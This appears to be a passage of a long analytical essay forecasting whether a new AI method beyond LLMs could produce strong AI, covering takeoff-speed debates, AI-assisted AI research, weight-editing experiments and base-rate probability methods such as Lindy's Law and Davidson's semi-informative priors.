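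But the money could speed up the field. Learning without human text has now had the kind of boost that put AlphaGo ahead of earlier Go programs. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation, says this kind of fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. If he is right, the neolabs are trying approaches that the leading companies no longer pursue.

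The most surprising method would be one that no journalist has heard of and no fund has backed. AlexNot, a two-person project published on a personal website, is about as obscure as anything that gets noticed.

### Could AI find the new method?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, bet in a talk that another architecture would bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs, and said he would go looking for such a "mega breakthrough". The psychologist and LLM critic Gary Marcus quotes the talk in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The quotation also includes "with AI's help", but Marcus put those words in brackets, so they may be a paraphrase. Marcus treats the remark as a retreat because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

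We can estimate the value of Altman's architecture from the 352-fold compute saving that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for the transformer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold saving equals about two and a half years of progress (10^2.5 is about 320). That would be a huge commercial advantage, but it wouldn't bring strong AI decades early. If budgets and algorithms stopped improving while chips kept improving at their usual 1.5-fold a year, the same saving would equal over fourteen years of progress. Both figures assume that the new architecture only saves compute. An architecture that could do something LLMs can't do at any size would be worth more.

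AI systems have already made discoveries. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and faster ways to multiply matrices. A computer can check many results of this kind with little computation, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Finding out whether a new architecture is better takes much more computation. An AI that tested thousands of designs with little compute for each might discard one that, like the transformer, far outperforms others only at large scale. It could do better by training each design at several sizes and comparing how fast the designs improve with size, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but this takes more compute per design.

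The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two groups that, in November, had an AI edit a model's weights directly, without training. At MIT, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, so it may have removed something that was getting in the way.

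The other group, from the University of Illinois and five other universities, let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights and test each edit up to 20 times. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three smaller versions of the model either changed nothing or broke themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. In both studies, the AI adjusted an existing model and did not invent a new kind.

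Research inside companies gives a better idea of how much AI contributes overall. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

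These two findings are more consistent than they may seem. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was higher, at just under double the old speed, so Claude probably also speeds up much of the work that people lead.

A faster laboratory may still produce mostly small improvements. In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to invention in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both resulting studies. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Although there were only two cases and companies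 have since released stronger models, the results suggest that agents could build and run experiments but could not yet judge which ones were worth doing.

That judgement could improve quickly if AI also helps to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues consider several outcomes for such a loop. Progress could keep accelerating if each advance makes the next one easier, or it could soon fade if the remaining ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They say there is no historical case to base a forecast on.

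### Which route would an AI-found method belong to?

If OpenAI's models found Altman's architecture and it became strong AI in 2030, that would still be on-trend, even if the design were strange. Lifland and colleagues already assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and part of that speed-up would have to come from inventions that nobody can name yet, so their forecast covers this case. Adding a separate probability for methods that AI discovers would count some of the same futures twice.

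If LLMs stall, the same discovery counts as part of the other route, even if LLMs do most of the searching. A small group could run thousands of copies of an LLM to try neglected ideas, including many that nobody has had the time or money to test properly. Claude already helped Case and Danger with the code and research for AlexNot.

Better LLMs therefore help the search for a new method but also leave less time for it. An unexpected breakthrough is probably most likely if LLMs become good enough to help with the search but then stall before reaching strong AI themselves.

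## How quickly could a new method become strong AI?

Byrnes expects the next method to give far less warning than deep learning did. He thinks researchers will finish nearly all the difficult work while hardly anyone is paying attention, and will have very little left to do once the method starts to impress people.

### Two years at most

Byrnes guesses that getting to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research after a new kind of AI first does something impressive that LLMs can't. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of research in two years. At the low end, a single training run might produce the first impressive result and superintelligence in the same week. Byrnes notes that the *AI 2027* scenario has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. He also guesses that the new method will reach superintelligence no more than two years after a time when it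 still looked irrelevant to strong AI.

His guess about compute is just as extreme. He expects the new method to need about a thousandth of what companies used to train LLMs in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in that year, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so strong AI would take 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the 2025 price that his reader gave ($200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP), that is about $13,000. Byrnes imagines a couple of weeks of training on perhaps ten H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best, so ten of them would need

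2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

and rather longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. His figures therefore roughly agree with one another, but they are still guesses, based on his opinions about what the brain computes.

Another reader doubted that so little hardware could hold enough information. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100 chips. Strong AI may need far fewer connections than a brain, but nobody knows. Even 1,250 chips would be a small number for the leading companies, though not for a small group.

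Byrnes expects so little work after the first impressive result because such a system would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, instead of copying people. Building a program that could play as well as a skilled human was hard, but getting from there to far beyond any human took little extra work. Byrnes thinks any problem that could stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing research, so its developers would have fixed it before anyone was impressed. Once the system matched a person, the developers could also make it bigger, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

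Developers could use the same tricks earlier, to get useful work out of a system that was still worse than a person. Progress would then look gradual. Byrnes replies that people who expect this have to name a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. They can't say of every ingredient that it is easy and something else will hold up progress. Byrnes can't think of such a bottleneck. He adds that if developers got stuck on details, they could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

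Failing to name a bottleneck is weak evidence that a new method would quickly become strong AI, though it is reasonable to ask for one. In 2012 nobody could have listed everything that separated AlexNet from ChatGPT, and the field still needed ten years to get from one to the other.

### Would a worse version come first?

Christiano (2018) makes the general case in *Takeoff speeds* for Greenblatt's view that a worse but useful version will come first because it is easier to build. If incredibly intelligent AI could transform the world, slightly worse AI could do nearly as much, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world already changing very fast.

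Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. Christiano's gradual path is thus extremely fast by ordinary standards, and he expected the whole process to take only a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also gives about a one-in-three chance to a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful without this gradual build-up.

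In a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky grants that a worse version of a technology always comes first, but he denies that it has to matter. An hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it was a slightly worse reactor that couldn't. None of the Wright brothers' prototypes was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. He asks which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expects regulations to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients gain almost nothing, because approval causes most of the delay.

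The reactor example partly supports Christiano. The unfinished reactor was useless as a source of power, but Fermi's team counted neutrons as they built it and knew how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction. An early version of an AI method could similarly be worthless to customers but very informative to its developers. Outsiders would get that warning only if the developers shared it.

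Christiano's argument works best when many companies are trying to make a technology useful, since one of them will probably sell each small improvement. A neglected method has few people working on it, and its early versions have to compete with LLMs. His economic prediction could also come true even if such a method developed suddenly. For example, LLMs could double world output in four years, and a different method could then go from useless to superhuman in a month.

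When a reader suggested that a new algorithm might suddenly make computers a hundred times faster at typical versions of a problem, Christiano said he knew of no such case with much economic impact, and that he would change his view a lot if such cases were common. The reader had seen one in his own unpublished research, on an obscure problem. The reader thought such leaps were rare on popular problems, because researchers have already found nearly the best algorithm, and more common on problems few people care about. Strong AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, since companies spend enormous sums on it but put most of the money into one approach.

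### Greenblatt's bottleneck

In a reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt named efficiency as a bottleneck. He thinks the first brain-like system to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Researchers would then have to close that gap, and he doubts that an outline of how the brain works would be enough to solve the remaining problems. He points out that LLMs took years to develop, even though a person could explain the core of a modern one in about thirty pages.

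*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of past progress in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take roughly five to seven years. MIRI's rates for catching up with existing models are much faster.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|
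| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 6.6 years |
| 4-fold (halving every 6 months) | 5 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's headline figure) | 1.7 years |

MIRI forecast a roughly 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At those rates, the time would be between sixteen months and ten years. All these rates come from LLMs. Byrnes thinks LLMs have had a long series of improvements partly because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would depend on them less.

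The gap may affect the cost of the first strong AI more than when it arrives. A thousand times 3 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. The leading companies can easily pay that, and Ineffable and AMI Labs have each raised five times as much. So Greenblatt's bottleneck could keep strong AI off a gaming chip for years without delaying the first strong AI. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a chip. Still, a company would be very unlikely to spend $200 million on a method that had produced no results, and its cheaper trial runs would give its own staff some warning.

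Greenblatt also draws a different lesson from DeepMind's Go programs, about how much ability improves with compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to slightly above the best, while the total compute used slightly less than tripled. Greenblatt estimates from this that ten times the compute raises ability by two to four human standard deviations (someone two standard deviations above average beats about 98% of people). Climbing from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would then take 30 to 300 times the compute. But he warns that comparing points within one training run can make progress look too fast. For AI that already matches top experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same climb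 would take nearly 40,000 times the compute.

Even this might not take long. If Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP were enough to produce an AI as capable as a skilled human, 40,000 times as much would be 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost roughly $500 million at 2025 prices. A rich company could afford that, though a small group couldn't.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether imitating humans would help. Greenblatt expects developers to add human data to a brain-like method, which would make its early versions useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would do harm, just as Alice would understand less if she automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, because training on miscellaneous code also improves them at other tasks. The history of Go supports Greenblatt here, since the original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and DeepMind stopped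 using them only in later versions.

Another commenter argued that the brain's method must consist of many separately useful parts, since evolution works in small steps that each have to help. Researchers who found some of the parts would then have a weaker but useful AI. A third replied that people copying a finished design need not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. That is possible, but only if researchers copy the brain rather than try out each idea as they find it.

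Greenblatt expects the transition to take six months to a few years, depending on how one defines it, with some chance of about a decade. He gives about 3% to a much more extreme case, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. His range overlaps with Byrnes's two years. They disagree more about whether a small group or a company with a huge cluster would build it, and how much everyone else would have seen beforehand.

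### Apes, feedback loops and cheap copies

AI Impacts considered several other reasons to expect a jump near strong AI and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. It first published its answers by early 2018, before there were LLMs to test them against.

Christiano, like AI Impacts, gives little weight to the gap between humans and other apes, since evolution did not select apes for usefulness. Developers aiming for usefulness could presumably build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable. Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Adding a few genes to an ape produced an animal that could learn physics, so some small changes in design must produce leaps of that kind. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting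 a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's point seems sound, but it leaves open whether engineers, who can try many designs that evolution never did, would have to make the leap in one step.

A similar argument is that if humans are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because their brains are larger, adding hardware to an AI might bring enormous gains. AI Impacts replies that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it. The exception would be a new algorithm that suddenly made extra hardware far more valuable, which an unexpected breakthrough could provide.

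Self-improvement could also produce something close to a jump, as each better AI helps to build the next. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate anything. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models showed very fast growth, and such models now exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes one in which early AIs speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages take far less time than expected. METR's findings at Anthropic also make AI Impacts' answer look weaker than it did in 2018. Byrnes's argument, however, doesn't depend on this feedback loop. He thinks that by the time a brain-like AI was excellent at AI research, it would already be good at everything else, and self-improvement would only shorten a transition that was nearly over.

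Copying software costs almost nothing, so one strong AI could quickly become millions. AI Impacts points out that a new audio player can also spread to every computer in the world, but with little effect, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump in ability only if the new method has already produced one. On this reasoning, the effect of a new method depends on how good LLMs are when it arrives. If they already do most office work, a million copies of something slightly better will change little at first, but if they have stalled well short of that, a million copies of a strong AI could matter enormously.

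The first AI that can replace a person at everything will also be much better than a person at some things. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to use everywhere, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people usually use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did with satellite navigation. But a computer's speed is little help to a driver who still has to steer. Speed could therefore be one ability that arrives all at once, which matters because Byrnes expects training to be at least a hundred times as fast as a human childhood.

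### Would the chips be ready?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a new method could skip the years of scaling up that transformers needed before ChatGPT, because companies have already done that scaling. If somebody invented one in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

How quickly a new method could become strong AI depends on whether it suits existing chips. Today's AI chips are fastest when they perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers. Transformers fit this pattern well, but it would be a poor fit for program search, which keeps branching in different directions, or for a brain-like network in which only a few scattered neurons were active at any moment. If a new method needed a thousandth of the arithmetic that a transformer does, but the chip performed that arithmetic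 at 1% of the rate, the method would be only ten times faster until somebody designed better chips for it, which usually takes years.

One of Byrnes's readers raised this problem but thought a large enough gain in efficiency would make it unimportant. Byrnes expects researchers to spend a few months making the method faster and more parallel before attempting a long run. Researchers also test ideas on the chips they have, so a method that runs badly on those chips is less likely to produce a promising result.

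Existing hardware matters even more if a method's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. With the same illustrative exponents as before (α/β = 0.8), a method that tied with transformers at 10²⁰ FLOP would need a sixteenth of their compute at 10²⁶. Companies took years to scale transformers across that range because they had to raise money and build data centres. A company that already owns the data centres could scale the new method that far in one run, so the advantage would appear all at once instead of growing over years.

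This is a different kind of surprise from the one Byrnes describes, since only someone with a very large cluster could produce it. It also makes past rates of progress a less reliable guide. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependent gains as weak evidence against extrapolating from those rates, and as possible support for either side of the argument about whether AI research will speed itself up.

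### Taking over where LLMs stop

Alexander also thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving as they grow. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have. He expects one of these to work and progress to resume where it left off, at about the same rate. If he is right, there is little room for a jump, and extending the LLM trend would give roughly the right date for strong AI even if LLMs never got there. A new method of this kind would therefore not be an unexpected breakthrough.

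Reasoning models offer a partial test of how quickly a new method could improve AI. On Epoch AI's index, they brought no large jump, as Alexander would expect, but they did speed up progress. Since they only refined LLMs, they are weak evidence about a method that would replace LLMs.

Progress would be slower than Alexander expects if none of the proposals worked. Byrnes thinks the missing piece is knowledge about the cortex, and a laboratory can't find that by trying old ideas for a few months. A stall might also frighten investors just when the laboratories needed money to test alternatives.

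A new method could become strong AI faster if it got much more out of the same compute. Alexander expects progress to be continuous because he thinks growing compute drives it and new paradigms only keep the extra compute useful. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that needed a thousandth as much compute would bring three years of progress at once, and more if growth has slowed. The change could look even sharper if the method learned from scratch, because it would start out worse than LLMs and wouldn't affect the trend until it overtook them.

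He also assumes that the leading laboratories decide when the search for an alternative begins. Silver, Sutton and LeCun are already looking for one. If one of them succeeds while LLMs are still improving, there will be no reason to date the new method's start from when LLMs stop improving.

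## How can a probability be put on such a breakthrough?

No new method has ever produced strong AI, so forecasters have no past rate to work from. They instead count or time something related, such as earlier advances in AI, and then guess how it bears on strong AI. The simplest method uses only how long people have already waited for strong AI.

### Waiting as long again

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that strong AI could be near even if it needs a new paradigm. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The transformer had appeared nine years earlier, so he put the median wait for an equally important advance at nine more years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the median was sixteen years.

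The same reasoning gives a probability for any period. Suppose the present is a random moment in the wait for some event, so that the share of the wait already past could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After *t* years, the wait will last at least *h* more only if that share is below t/(t + h). The chance that the event comes sooner is what remains:

P(within h more years) = h / (t + h)

The chance reaches 25% when *h* is a third of *t*. Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years, and the same chance of another advance like deep learning within five years.

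Over 25 years, the answer depends heavily on what is timed.

| Event | Years so far (t) | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| An advance like the transformer | 9 | 74% |
| An advance like deep learning | 16 | 61% |
| Strong AI itself, counted from 1956 | 70 | 26% |

Only the last row is a probability of strong AI, and it covers every route. The other rows give the chance of a large advance, which might not be enough. Alexander chooses among those rows by asking how different strong AI would have to be from LLMs. LeCun thinks the first strong AI may still use deep learning, so on his view it would need an advance about as new as the transformer. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which could be a bigger change. On LeCun's view, the chance of strong AI would be 74% only if the next advance as big as the transformer were certain to produce it.

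Alexander thinks the real waits will be shorter. Easy discoveries run out, but a growing field has more people looking for the hard ones, and he expects these effects to roughly cancel. But AI research has been growing unusually fast, and AI systems are now contributing to it.

A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* questions the assumption that the present is a random moment. If the number of people interested in the date of strong AI keeps growing, most of them will live near the time it arrives. With exponential growth, the typical person lives one doubling before then. If the number doubled every ten years, the median wait would be ten years instead of seventy.

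The rule would also have given a poor forecast in 1976. Nine years after the network with several layers, it would have put the chance of another landmark by 2001 at 74%, but Alexander's list has none until 2010. One miss at those odds is weak evidence against the rule, though it shows that a field can go far longer without a landmark than the rule suggests.

### Davidson's correction

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, treating each year since 1956 as a failed attempt. After 64 failures, the chance of failing again the next year is 65/66, then 66/67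 the year after. Multiplying these yearly chances through 2036 gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by then, and so about a 20% chance of AGI.

Alexander's rule gives the same result, since 16/(64 + 16) is also 20%. With today's 70 failures and 25 more years, both rules give 26%. Any objection to Laplace's rule therefore applies to the last row of the table too.

Davidson's main objection is that the rule starts out far too optimistic. It gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If each attempt took a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Seventy years of failure have lowered the rule's estimates, but its initial optimism still inflates them.

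Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then in the version he mostly uses, the chance of success within *h* years after *n* failed years is

h / (N − 1 + n + h)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting N = 300 has about the same effect as adding 300 years of failure to the record.

To choose *N*, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of things:

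- He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had set out to achieve. The median took 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he adjusted for that and got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- He assumed that two technologies in history had transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a probability below 1/130.
- Researchers are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies at present. If each had a high yearly chance, the world would get them much faster than seems realistic, so he put the limit at about 1/100.
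- An unsolved mathematical conjecture has a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in a given year.

He considers all four arguments weak, but he used them to set a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The last column of the table below applies his formula to the present, with 70 years of failure so far and 25 years to go.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Strong AI by 2051, seen from 2026 |
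|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 26% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 2% |

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a field growing this fast. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work instead, and to 15% when he counted compute. He then averaged several versions and included a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, which gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

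Davidson's estimate depends far more on his choice of starting value than on treating AI research as a series of yearly trials. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because the "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear event and can't have a sensible probability. AI research is certainly unlike rolling a die once a year, but Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower probabilities at first, and after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two.

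A more serious limitation is that he deliberately leaves out all evidence of how close AI has come, which is most of what has changed forecasters' minds since 2021. The omission matters less for an unexpected breakthrough, because if LLMs turned out to be a dead end, their successes would be a poor guide to how close other methods were. In that case, 2% to 13% by 2051 would be a reasonable starting estimate.

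### Counting landmarks

Another approach uses all the landmarks on Alexander's list, not just the latest. Six in 70 years is about one every twelve years, or 2.1 in 25 years. If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one more by 2051 is

1 − e^(−25 × 6/70) = 88%

None of the six has been enough for strong AI so far. If each new landmark has a chance *q* of being enough, only that fraction of them counts:

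P(a sufficient landmark within 25 years) = 1 − e^(−25 × q × 6/70)

This comes to 19% if *q* is 10%, and 4% if *q* is 2%. Both values of *q* are illustrative. We can't tell from the record which is closer to the truth, because six insufficient landmarks in a row would be unsurprising in either case. The chance of such a run is 53% if *q* is 10%, and 89% if *q* is 2%. Even if *q* were 30%, the chance would be about one in eight.

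The count of six is also open to dispute. Human feedback and long reasoning refined LLMs, so further advances like those would belong to the on-trend route. If only three of the six count as new kinds of method, the results fall to about 10% and 2%. Four of the six have come since 2010, and at that rate the results would rise to 46% and 12%. But that rate is hard to justify here, because Alexander was listing the steps that led to LLMs, and most of the recent ones took place within that paradigm.

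A method must also appear early enough to be developed into strong AI by 2051. If development took five years, only landmarks in the next 20 years would count, and the 19% would fall to 16%. If it took 26 years, the time deep learning took to go from a popular idea to AlexNet, only a method that already exists could become strong AI in time. Byrnes's guess of two years or less would hardly change the estimate.

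### A race between two routes

A left-field method also has to arrive before LLMs get there. Let *a* be the hazard rate of the left-field route, meaning its chance per year of producing strong AI if nobody has done so yet, and let *b* be the hazard rate of the on-trend route. If both rates stay constant, the chance that the left-field route arrives first within *H* years is

a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)H))

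The second factor is the chance that either route arrives in time, and the first is the left-field route's share of it. Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 7%. Over 25 years, the left-field route then has an 11% chance of arriving first, compared with 22% if it ran alone. The on-trend route has a 76% chance of arriving first, and in the remaining 14% nobody has built strong AI by 2051. (The three add up to 101% because of rounding.)

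Like the 1%, the 7% is illustrative, but it corresponds to a median of about ten years, which is close to Alexander's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. The next table keeps the left-field rate at 1% and varies the other rate.

| On-trend hazard rate | On-trend strong AI by 2051, if it ran alone | Left-field route arrives first by 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (LLMs never get there) | 0% | 22% |
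| 2% | 39% | 18% |
| 7% | 83% | 11% |
| 20% | 99% | 5% |

These figures slightly overstate the chance of the left-field route, because they count a new method even if it reaches strong AI only a month before LLMs would. Requiring a lead of at least five years lowers the 11% to under 8%, and requiring at least ten lowers it to about 5%.

Constant rates also leave out the uncertainty about whether LLMs will lead to strong AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that LLMs are on course for strong AI, with a hazard rate of 20%, and a 30% chance that they never reach it. The left-field route then has a 10% chance overall, close to the earlier 11%, but two-thirds of that chance comes from futures in which LLMs fail. Someone who becomes more confident that LLMs will reach strong AI should therefore lower their estimate for a left-field breakthrough, even as they raise their estimate for strong AI overall.

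### Ten steps to 0.4%

Some forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome by breaking the path to it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, using ten probabilities that each assume the earlier steps have succeeded. They entered their estimate in a contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10% to 45%.

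| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
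| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It is this low largely because transformative AGI is defined as doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and as already being in wide use. Strong AI doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. Without the steps about running costs, robots and mass production, the remaining probabilities multiply to 9%, and the two steps about inventing the technology alone give 24%.

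A common objection to such estimates is that the steps aren't independent. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. If all ten depended on a single cause, it would be 80%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and concede that almost any product of ten probabilities will be low. They say they avoided the problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that people would build chip factories much faster in a world close to AGI. Their method is mathematically correct if they did this fully, but that is hard because the fifth step requires imagining a world in which four unlikely things have already happened.

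An unexpected breakthrough makes it harder still. The 16% for running costs is based mainly on the human brain, which is assumed to perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, with a wide margin either way. If the new algorithm were as efficient as Byrnes expects, success at the first step would make the third and fifth nearly certain. Raising those two to 95% each and leaving the rest unchanged takes the product from 0.4% to about 5%. The first step could also succeed without such an efficient algorithm, so 95% shouldn't be used for every case. But an estimate this low should explicitly allow for the efficient one.

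### How low can an estimate go?

Even a careful argument for a tiny probability may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance of the catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

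P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The chance that both are true is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. The total probability of catastrophe can't be lower than that, however small the risk is if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

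Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety study for the RHIC particle collider used around 30 steps to show that the risk of turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk.

The omission can also be something that nobody knows yet. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not allow for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity. An argument that no new method will bring strong AI by some date is particularly prone to this mistake, since a new method may depend on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

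To apply the formula to the 0.4%, suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, and a 20% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if it is. The total is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.3%, nearly all of it from the second term. If we keep the second assumption, the total stays below 1% only if the chance that the argument is unsound is below about 3%, which would be remarkably low for an argument that rests on ten guesses about the next twenty years.

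Although a mistake could also have made the estimate too high, allowing for mistakes raises an estimate close to zero, because there is far more room for the truth to lie above it than below. Allowing for mistakes lowers estimates close to 100% and has little effect on those in the middle. Ord and colleagues also apply this argument to their own method. If there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in ten million.

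The formula doesn't make every far-fetched idea a serious possibility, because P(X | not A) still needs some support. If an argument that dropping a pencil is safe turned out to be flawed, dropping it would still be harmless. Strong AI has such support, because brains show that it is possible and well-funded people are trying to build it.

A second argument makes the estimate more reliable if it is independent of the first. Alexander's rule and Laplace's rule aren't independent, because they are nearly the same formula applied to the same start date.

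### What do specialists guess?

Direct judgement can include things the formulas leave out, such as whether current research on alternatives looks promising. Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years", from June 2025, means roughly 2030 to 2050. He thinks the breakthrough could come by 2030 because GPT-4 appeared only five years after the first LLMs, and the next method could use existing data centres and specialists. It could also take until 2050, because nobody knows how hard the missing idea is to find. If "probably" means a 75% chance by 2050, his hazard rate averages about 5.5% a year, well above the 1% used earlier.

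The reader who pointed out how cheap a human lifetime's worth of computing has become was more cautious. He thought that this and the growth of investment should not, by themselves, raise anyone's estimate of the chance of strong AI within ten years above about 25%. If the chance per year stays constant, 25% in ten years becomes 51% in 25, so even this ceiling is fairly high.

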